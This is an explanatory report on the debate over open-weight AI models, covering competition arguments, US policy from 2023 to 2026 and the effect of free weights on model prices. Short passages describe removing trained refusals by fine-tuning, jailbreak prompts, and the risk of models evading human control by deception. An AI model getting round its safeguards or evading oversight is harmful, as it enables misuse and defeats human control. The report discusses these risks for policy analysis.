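# Open-weight AI models: the competition case for releasing them and the misuse case for restricting them

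## What open weights are and how the two arguments arose

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 3.1 is one example, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released others. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights and offers the model as an online service. Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters of release argue mainly that it increases competition, because free weights let small firms build AI products without depending on a handful of very large ones. The main argument for restriction is that criminals and terrorists can also download and misuse a published model, and nobody can take it back.

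### Weights, training and hosting

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. A US executive order of October 2023 defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" (Federal Register, 2023). Together the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, though a single weight means little by itself.

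Training sets the values of a model's weights, which start out close to random. Software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or word fragment) with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The training text for a large language model runs to trillions of tokens, according to *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy. Developers usually then train the model further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so anyone who can change the weights can alter it.

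Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, scarce engineers and a great deal of money, and it produces a set of files. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk and costs next to nothing to copy. Both arguments start from this gap between the cost of making weights and the cost of copying them.

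To use a model, someone must load its files onto suitable chips and run it, which is called hosting. The developer of a closed model hosts it or contracts a cloud company to do so. Customers type into a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through a service the developer controls, so the developer can record requests, block answers, close accounts, raise the price or retire the model.

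Users of an open-weight model can choose their own host. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some of these models are small enough for a personal device, while others need specialised hardware. Kimi K3 is too large for a laptop, so a small firm that wants it will usually rent it from a hosting company, but the firm can pick among hosts and move if one treats it badly. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. That gave Moonshot its own reason to want other hosts, since publishing the weights would let them serve the customers it could not.

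Users can also modify downloaded weights to make a different model. They can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples, such as text in a language that the original data barely covered. They can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware (quantisation), cut out the parts that contribute least (pruning), or merge several models into one. All of this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. People with bad intentions can use the same techniques. Someone who fine-tunes a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests can erode its refusals and then distribute the altered copy.

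Closed models can also be tampered with. Users get around their safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to draw out answers that the developer meant to block, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the protections that OpenAI had trained into GPT-4. The developer of a closed model can notice such an attack, fix the weakness and shut out the attacker. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old one still works for everyone who has a copy. Having a copy also benefits ordinary users, who can keep using a version they like, run it without an internet connection, study its internal workings, and process confidential records without sending them to another company.

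### The two arguments

The competition argument begins with the cost of entry. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, another chapter of the 2024 report, contrasts one company's plan to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips by the end of that year with the hundreds that leading universities had. Those who cannot train a model have to rent one on the owner's terms. Lina Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) told startup founders that open weights could free them from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", such as a sudden and steep rise in the price of API access, and let them spend their capital on products instead of training. The underlying fear is that a few firms will control AI, and with it the terms on which everyone else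 does business.

The misuse argument rests on the fear that anyone will be able to use dangerous AI, including the few people who want to do harm on a large scale. It concerns the most capable models, which the 2023 executive order calls "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register text gives examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model falls under the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. This matters for open weights because a closed service can combine trained refusals with monitoring and account bans, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards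 in its weights, which users can often remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, also found misuse harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Both arguments rest on the developer's loss of control over a model once others have downloaded its weights. A startup that has built its product on those weights can keep using them even if the developer raises its prices, changes its policies or goes bankrupt. The developer can't cut off a fraudster who has the same weights either, and if it kept the power to do so, it could also cut off the startup. A hospital can run the model in its own building and keep patient records there, but the developer also can't see when somebody running the model privately asks it for help with a pathogen.

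Few people who accept one of these arguments reject the other outright. In the same speech, Khan called the risk from bad actors serious and no longer speculative, since people were already cloning voices to defraud consumers and making sexual images of others without their consent. Hedlin describes the danger of models with no "kill switch" but still thinks a US ban would be a big mistake, because Chinese models would fill the gap. How much the arguments conflict also depends on the model. A small model that runs on a phone is useful to a startup and worries few people. The conflict is greatest near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, because new dangerous abilities tend to appear there first and a free alternative at that level would put the most pressure on the leading firms.

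### From the 2023 executive order to late 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 contains both arguments: publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". Biden gave the secretary of commerce 270 days to consult the public through NTIA and report back, but did not restrict publication. The consultation was to cover the removal of safeguards, the benefits for innovation and safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing the risks. A separate section of the order required the secretary to make developers of potential dual-use models disclose who held the weights and how the weights were protected from theft. Until the department set its own criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the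 training data were mainly biological sequences.

NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to respond. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), acknowledged that "openness" and "wide availability" had no agreed definition. NTIA cited the worry that a small group of organisations would hold all access to advanced models, and the hope that smaller firms could add value by adapting what the large developers had built. It also raised the arguments for restriction, which were the falling cost of fine-tuning for malicious ends and the lack of any monitoring that might catch mass disinformation or fake intimate images. *NTIA solicits comments on open weight AI models* quotes Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, as saying that the models' accessibility could unleash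 innovation and "also poses serious risks".

The first official answers came in July 2024. FTC staff published the post *On Open-Weights Foundation Models* on 10 July (TechFreedom, *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024*, 2024), and Khan gave her speech on 25 July. On 30 July NTIA (2024) released its report, which embraced openness but called for active monitoring of the risks. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting weights, but that the government should keep the option to do so for certain future models.

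President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). NTIA had already finished its study, so the report still offers evidence and advice, but the order behind it no longer binds any agency or developer.

In the same month, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A year earlier, NTIA's notice in the Federal Register had listed Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as sources of open models, but no Chinese developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model to score as high. After R1's release, an American rule against releasing weights could no longer be expected to keep strong open models out of circulation. R1 mattered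 less commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one did economically valuable work with it, which is surely too sweeping. The paper contrasts R1 with two Chinese models of mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which it judges capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that have earned Anthropic its revenue.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, amid growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly for security and partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones. On 24 July Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Moonshot released K3's weights three days later. By mid-October Washington had turned to narrower measures, such as procurement bans, rather than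 a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts the leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more to the misuse argument than general scores do.

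## What competition agencies and the NTIA said in 2024 and since

The official competition case for open weights comes mostly from three US texts of July 2024: a blog post by FTC staff, a speech by FTC chair Lina Khan and a report by the NTIA. In the same month, competition officials from the EU, the UK and the US issued a joint statement on AI, which bears on open weights only indirectly. None of the four texts had the force of law, and all predate DeepSeek's R1.

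### The FTC staff post and the joint statement

In their post of 10 July, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology argued by analogy with open-source software that open-weight models could increase innovation, strengthen competition, widen consumer choice and lower costs. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research* quotes them as writing that the history of open-source software "provides a vision of the value that could result" from open weights. Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, soon restated this possibility as fact, praising the staff for correctly noting that open-weight models "enable" innovation, drive competition and reduce costs.

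Jung also repeated the staff's point that running a model on a person's own device can improve privacy and security, and acknowledged that open weights carry risks. TechFreedom, the think tank Jung spoke for, wanted the FTC to handle those risks with its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It preferred this to new rules such as California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. The FTC mostly uses this power after harm has occurred and against people it can find, so the power suits consumer fraud much better than a single catastrophic attack.

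The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager et al., 2024) followed on 23 July, signed by Margrethe Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Jonathan Kanter for the US Justice Department, and Khan. They feared that a few companies would control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that model developers need. They also feared that large digital firms would use their hold on distribution to extend their power into AI, and would neutralise challengers through partnerships and investments. They offered general principles: fair dealing, products that work with one another, and real choice for businesses and consumers.

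The agencies did not mention open models in the statement. Their principles could support a case for open weights, since a free model gives customers another choice and is harder to lock them into. But publishing weights does not increase the supply of chips or get a startup's product onto phones or into office software. The statement therefore does not commit the Commission or the CMA to a view on whether developers should publish weights.

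Two of its remarks bear on the later dispute. The officials promised to use their powers before risks to competition turned into "entrenched or irreversible harms". Safety researchers give a similar reason for acting before a release, although the officials were concerned with market power. The officials also said they would closely examine any claim that making products work together requires sacrifices of privacy or security. Competition officials have often heard such claims from large firms protecting their own interests, and they are equally suspicious of arguments for keeping models closed.

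### Khan's speech to startup founders

Two days later Khan spoke at Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups. She began with Linux, a free operating system that volunteers helped to build and that now runs computers at the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. She said open-weight models had "the potential" to lower costs and barriers to entry in a similar way, but stressed that it was early days. She gave no figures and named no AI company that had entered a market thanks to open weights. She was firmer about the problem, saying that foundation models are expensive to build and that founders had told the FTC that dominant firms were monopolising talent, data and other inputs.

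Khan attached three caveats, two of them about competition itself. The first was that some firms use openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then restrict access once users depend on them. She cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, in which the agency alleged that Meta had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook and later cut off those that challenged it. The comparison is imperfect because an app that loses its connection to Facebook stops working, whereas a startup keeps the weights it has downloaded and loses only the improved versions. But AI moves so fast that being stuck with last year's model can be nearly as bad.

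Khan's other competition caveat concerned licences. A developer can publish weights on terms that stop others from using them to compete seriously, so a startup could obtain the weights without the freedom Khan was promising.

The third caveat was misuse, for which Khan's only examples were voice-clone fraud and non-consensual sexual images, including images of children. She did not mention biological or chemical weapons, or attacks on infrastructure, although the 2023 executive order had defined dual-use models largely by such dangers.

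That omission limits how far her speech can settle the dispute. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reports that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models well below the size the order was concerned with. Keeping the largest models closed would do little to prevent this. Khan discussed the benefits of open weights alongside harms that small models already cause, but did not weigh those benefits against the rarer and much larger harms that lead safety researchers to ask for restrictions on frontier models.

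She called openness "just one way" to help startups and spent much of the speech on others: the FTC's work against noncompete clauses that restrict where engineers can work, its lawsuit to block Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and its inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

### NTIA's three options

NTIA was the only one of these bodies ordered to weigh both arguments. It received 332 comments on its notice and held two public events before publishing its report. It tried to count only marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other existing technologies. It used these to compare three courses of action for the government.

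NTIA listed several ways the government could restrict the publication of model weights, from an outright ban or export controls to staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step as it learns how people use the model. Restriction might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and might deny rival countries models to build on. But NTIA expected restrictions to slow research, including safety research, and to push talent and investment to more permissive countries. The risks would also persist if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar limits. Some commenters added that the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software.

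At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or promote openness through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and might help academic researchers regain some of the ground they had lost to private companies. NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to anticipate risks. If a model created new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

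NTIA chose a middle course, which was to watch for specific risks and build the capacity to respond. It acknowledged that monitoring costs public money, that compelled disclosure could expose trade secrets, and that the paperwork would burden small companies most, though open weights are meant to help them. Done badly, monitoring could use up a budget without reducing risk by much.

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". The qualifier matters because NTIA also found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions would never be warranted. It added that a ban would prevent research that might settle the question. This is a reasonable argument for waiting while models are fairly harmless, but it gets weaker as they become more dangerous, because a model can't be recalled if its release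 turns out badly.

The finding also rested on the models of mid-2024. NTIA judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already get from the internet. It warned that this might change with models trained on sensitive data, or with a marked improvement in multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, built for that kind of reasoning, came out less than six months later. NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant danger in the near term. The report assessed a generation of models that NTIA expected to be overtaken, so it does not prove that open weights are safe today.

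### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA wanted the government to list specific risks and set indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each. An appendix gives the example of the risk that AI increases the number of people able to make a weapon. One indicator is the expertise someone needs to use the model for that purpose. The scale runs from a specialised doctorate through a master's degree and a bachelor's degree or serious hobby down to the knowledge of an average adult. Another indicator is where that person could get the materials. The case for intervening grows as the required expertise falls and the materials become easier to find. The example is only an illustration, and NTIA set no actual thresholds.

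Under NTIA's plan, the evidence would come from audits, government and outside research, and tests of models before their release. Tests of closed models were especially important because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later, so a dangerous ability in a closed model serves as an early warning. NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", meaning the time officials have to decide what to do.

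To evaluate the evidence, officials would track this lag and develop better ways to identify models that deserve scrutiny. NTIA distrusted simple measures of size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. The agency suggested considering ten factors, including a model's training data, number of users, and measured performance on particular tasks.

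Under NTIA's approach, the government would act if a model's marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefit. It could forbid the model's release, allow public use only through a hosted service, or require websites that distribute models not to host the weights. NTIA thought such restrictions would heavily burden the open-weight ecosystem and should require significant evidence. It expected that other measures, such as controls on dangerous physical materials or better filters for phishing emails, would often work better.

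NTIA described a weakness in the plan. Most research examines models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released. Testing closed models first would partly address this if the government could test, decide and act before open models caught up. In 2024 NTIA put that lag at "months or years", and admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. As of late 2026, the lag is three to seven months, depending on the measure. NTIA's study took nine months from the president's order to the published report.

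The scheme can still be useful with so little lead time, but officials would have to settle the thresholds and responses in advance. They would also need other governments to agree. NTIA noted that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights depends heavily on what other countries do, and this matters more now that the strongest open-weight models come from China.

### NTIA's doubts about competition

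The NTIA report's executive summary lists among the benefits of open models that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". NTIA was much more cautious in the competition chapter, where it called the effect on market concentration uncertain and thought open weights "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry". Publishing one model's weights does not give anyone the chips and engineers to train the next one, and NTIA expected the cost of training leading models to keep rising.

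It expected the gains to come downstream, among firms that build products on top of models. A startup can turn an open model into a customer-service tool, a search engine or a legal analysis program without paying to develop a model or renting one from a rival. Small communities that no large company finds profitable to serve might get products of their own.

To gain these benefits, a firm with the weights still needs computing power to run them and often data to adapt them. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups pointed out in their comment that nothing obliged the large cloud companies to host open models, and that these companies could favour their own models. RAND, a research organisation, told NTIA that the outcome would depend on how open models compared with closed ones in price and performance, and on whether large firms could adapt and serve models more cheaply than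 small ones.

NTIA's sharpest warning was that open weights might create "the perception of more competition", with many companies offering many products while a few firms still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff behind them. Like the FTC staff, it used open-source software as a precedent, but it drew a different lesson. Open-source software has created enormous value, yet a handful of companies came to dominate the technology sector while it was in wide use. The success of Linux is therefore good evidence that free software can support a great deal of new business, but much weaker evidence about who ends up with power. A company that gives its software away can set the standard that others build on, benefit from their unpaid improvements and push out competitors. NTIA thought something similar could happen in AI.

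There were also doubts about the effect on research. The developer of an open model usually doesn't see how people use it, and so lacks the records that closed developers use to improve their models. If customers switch to free models, the developers who pay for expensive research may also earn less and invest less. NTIA did not try to estimate the size of these effects. Its competition chapter relies mainly on public comments and academic work, so its view of the market for advanced models is a forecast. The coding ability of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 challenges that forecast more than any open model of 2024 did.

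### The agencies since 2025

The competition argument fared better than the documents after the US administration changed. President Trump revoked the order behind the NTIA report. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, citing Wired, reports that the FTC took down at least three posts on AI by Khan's staff, including the one on open weights. The FTC no longer offers that post to the public as its staff's work, though removing it does not necessarily mean the agency rejects its argument.

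The Justice Department took up much the same argument. In a speech on 18 September 2025, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, who then led the Antitrust Division, said that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups and Little Tech" (date from Bloomberg Law, *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says*, 2025). She quoted the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House said open models are valuable because startups can use them without depending on a closed provider. Khan had given founders the same reason a year earlier. Slater also repeated, almost word for word, the joint statement's sentence about innovation growing as AI products work together, although the previous administration had issued that statement with its foreign counterparts.

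Slater said that a "truly open-source" model must not be one that a single vendor maintains alone while exerting undue influence and imposing restrictions. This condition resembles Khan's caveat about licences but could go further. Llama and Kimi each have a single developer that trains new versions and sets the release terms, so on a strict reading few leading open-weight models might qualify. Slater did not say how an enforcer would decide which models do. Khan had mentioned fraud and sexual imagery, but Slater named no misuse risks. Her concern about AI models was that everyone might be subject to the biases of a few of them, and her remedy was more competition.

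She left office in February 2026 after disputes over large mergers, according to the Associated Press' *Top Trump antitrust official leaves post following disputes over big mergers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* cites people familiar with the matter who said the White House had asked her to resign. Omeed Assefi took over as acting head. Neither account connects her departure with open models. Still, hers was the clearest endorsement of open weights from a Trump antitrust official, and she no longer speaks for the department.

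Khan's position on open weights has lapsed at the FTC, with no visible replacement. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, does not appear to have issued a statement on open weights, but he has commented on related questions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson, without naming Anthropic, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for such an exemption and for new regulation at the same time. He called what they wanted "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and noted that the president would set AI policy, so his remarks hint at how he might receive a proposal to restrict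 weights but are not the agency's position.

A month earlier, the FTC chairman had seen the main competition problem in the supply of chips, power and construction that AI developers need. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) quotes him as calling competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious". His view fits NTIA's point that free weights don't change who controls computing power, but it fits less well with Khan's picture of startups at the mercy of a few model owners. Free weights may be one reason competition is so fierce, or startups may need them less than Khan supposed. Which explanation is closer to the truth depends on how free models have affected the prices and terms that closed developers can set.

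## How free weights put pressure on prices and market power

A free model can limit what a closed developer charges even if most customers never use it, because those customers could switch to it. In 2025, open models were far cheaper than closed ones, yet closed developers rarely changed their list prices. In mid-2026, closed developers cut those prices sharply. Open models were probably one cause, along with falling costs and competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. There is much weaker evidence that free weights reduce the largest companies' control over chips, cloud computing and distribution.

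### From training costs to a price ceiling

Training costs favour a few large firms, because a developer pays for training once, however many customers it gets. If training costs F, the computing needed to process a million tokens costs c, and the developer sells q million tokens, it must charge an average of c + F/q per million tokens to break even. A firm with a tenth of the leader's sales has to recover ten times as much training cost from each token, so it must charge more, lose money or train a cheaper and probably worse model.

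With free weights, F is zero for new entrants, so many firms can each rent chips, load the model and break even at a price of c. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, contrast GPT-5, which only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold, with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, which 16 companies hosted. Since all 16 offered the same model, they had to compete on price, speed and reliability, and this competition pushes the price towards c.

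Selling a closed model through several cloud companies does not have this effect, because the developer normally sets the price. Nagle and Yue found that Anthropic, Amazon and Google all charged the same price for Claude Sonnet 4. When OpenAI cut two of its prices in July 2026, Amazon's cloud service made the same cuts that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

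The price of an open model limits what a closed developer can charge a given buyer:

P(closed) ≤ P(open) + V

V is the most this buyer would pay for the closed model's better quality and convenience. If the closed model costs more than the right-hand side, the buyer is better off with the open one. V varies by buyer and is negative for those who would choose the open model even at the same price, for instance to keep data in-house.

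A company that uses a small model to sort customer emails might process a billion input tokens and generate 100 million output tokens a month. The table shows what this would cost with DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Flash and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, at the prices listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
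|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 launch price | $0.14 | $0.28 | $168 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna before 30 July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $1,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $320 |

If Luna's advantages are worth $400 a month to this company, OpenAI can charge it at most $568 a month. The new price is low enough to win the sale. At the old price, OpenAI would have won it only if the company valued those advantages at $1,432 a month or more.

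The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens for a task, which is often untrue. It also leaves out the discounted "cache" price for text a model has already processed. Coding agents reread the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that these rereads make up 96 to 99% of their token costs. DeepSeek's price advantage is larger for that kind of work, because V4 Flash launched at 0.28 cents per million cached tokens, about a seventh of Luna's new price of 2 cents.

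A closed developer can respond to a cheap open model without cutting its prices. It can give up the customers with a low V and keep charging the others the same price. It can also sell a cheap small model to the low-V customers and an expensive large one to the rest.

### How much hosts compete

The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth mainly to hosts of open models. At least ten hosts served each of the 14 most widely available open models, but 137 others had only one. Prices for the same open model also varied widely between hosts, partly because faster hosts charged more. Competition therefore lowers prices, but some hosts still charge more than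 their costs.

Licences also affect price competition. TokenMonopoly's price comparison, *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, lists 22 hosts for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 model. For 150 million input and 30 million output tokens a month, Moonshot charges $263, and eleven of the other hosts charge less, the cheapest $204. The licence for the newer Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

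On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven hosts were already offering the model through OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 for input and $15 for output (Willison, 2026). The licence may not be the only reason they matched that price, since K3 is expensive to run and hosts had had little time to reduce that cost. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page later showed output prices from $9.60 to $18, so some competition had begun despite the licence.

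### Benefits other than price

Open weights also protect customers from sudden changes in a supplier's terms. According to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), the infrastructure company Telnyx was running 1,000 AI agents on one of Anthropic's best models, paying $200 per employee for a subscription, when Anthropic changed its rules on third-party use. With an open model, Telnyx could have moved to another host. Even a firm that stays with a closed model can use an open one as a fallback when it negotiates.

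Some customers lose access altogether. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a video creator in Chengdu whose Claude account had been blocked again because Anthropic does not serve China. Liu also interviewed an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of daily work. The entrepreneur does not have to send data to anyone, whereas a firm that rents an open model still sends its data to the host.

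Marketplaces like OpenRouter let developers switch models by editing a line of code. This helps providers of closed models win customers back as much as it helps providers of open models take them away.

### Prices and usage in 2025

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. The usage-weighted average price per million tokens that summer was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, or 87% less for open models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, yet they handled only about a fifth of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues, who also used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, found a similar price gap between open and closed models on OpenRouter with equal benchmark scores.

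The large gap did not force closed developers to cut their list prices. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and new versions often cost the same as the ones they replaced. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations and open models in 10.5%. Customers still got far more for their money, because the lowest price for GPT-4's level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Both open and closed developers were releasing better and cheaper models, so this fall does not measure the contribution of open models alone.

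In a simulation, Nagle and Yue moved users of each closed model to an open one that scored higher on benchmarks and cost less, wherever one existed. Average prices fell by about 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, customers' savings would have been an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate is very rough because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market and the calculation treats benchmark scores as a full measure of quality.

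Nagle and Yue also ran the comparison in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This would have cost those users between $350 million and $1.23 billion, which is a better guide to what open models were saving people at the time. But the calculation holds closed developers' prices fixed, so it doesn't address the main question about competition, which is how far those prices would rise without open models. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do hold closed prices down, but their data could not establish it.

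### The price cuts of 2026

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came only three weeks after launch, whereas such cuts usually take months. In August OpenAI cut the price of its larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it launched a successor at half the reduced price. Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026) reports that Google introduced Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of the previous version and that Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

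Good circumstantial evidence suggests that open models contributed. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that American developers were fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. According to Techzine, DeepSeek had cut the output price of its open-weight V4-Pro from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens in May. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with its July price cut, and Woolf concludes from the chart that Luna would have lost to V4-Pro at Luna's old price.

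OpenAI attributed its 80% price cut to greater efficiency. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), it says that one set of improvements lowered the cost of serving the model by 20% and another made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together these would reduce costs by roughly 30%, so other savings or a lower profit margin must explain the rest of the cut.

Closed developers were also competing with each other. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected similar ones from Anthropic, as both companies prepared to go public. On 22 September, both announced cheaper models. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 needed less computing than the previous version and that the price reflected this.

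The pattern of the cuts helps somewhat to separate these causes. If open models were the main pressure, the cuts should have been largest where cheap open models were good enough for most of the work. The July cuts fit that pattern, at 80% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model, 20% for the middle one and nothing for the largest. But by the end of September OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, well below Moonshot's own price for K3. Competition from K3 at Moonshot's price could hardly have forced OpenAI to go so low. Rivalry with Anthropic and falling costs explain this later cut better.

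Use of open models also grew quickly in 2026, at least among customers who buy through marketplaces and gateways. The open share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as a cheap closed coding model from xAI became popular, according to Demirer and colleagues. By early June 2026 it had reached 69% of the tokens that could be assigned to a named model, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). On the software company Vercel's gateway, which also offers many models, the open share rose from about 11% in April to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

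These shares cover only part of the market. VentureBeat cites a conservative estimate that OpenRouter carries about 3% of the world's tokens, and its figures exclude direct sales by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users of such services can also switch between models unusually easily. More tokens don't necessarily mean more revenue, either. Eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August were Chinese, but Liu reports that American models still attracted more spending, and that Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

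### Why buyers keep paying for closed models

Some buyers need the extra ability. A model that scores 10% lower on a benchmark can fail much more often on a long programming job, and the time a programmer spends finding an error may cost more than the buyer saves on tokens. Other tasks require much less ability. Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter in late 2025, people who used models for search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those who used them for translation paid $0.17.

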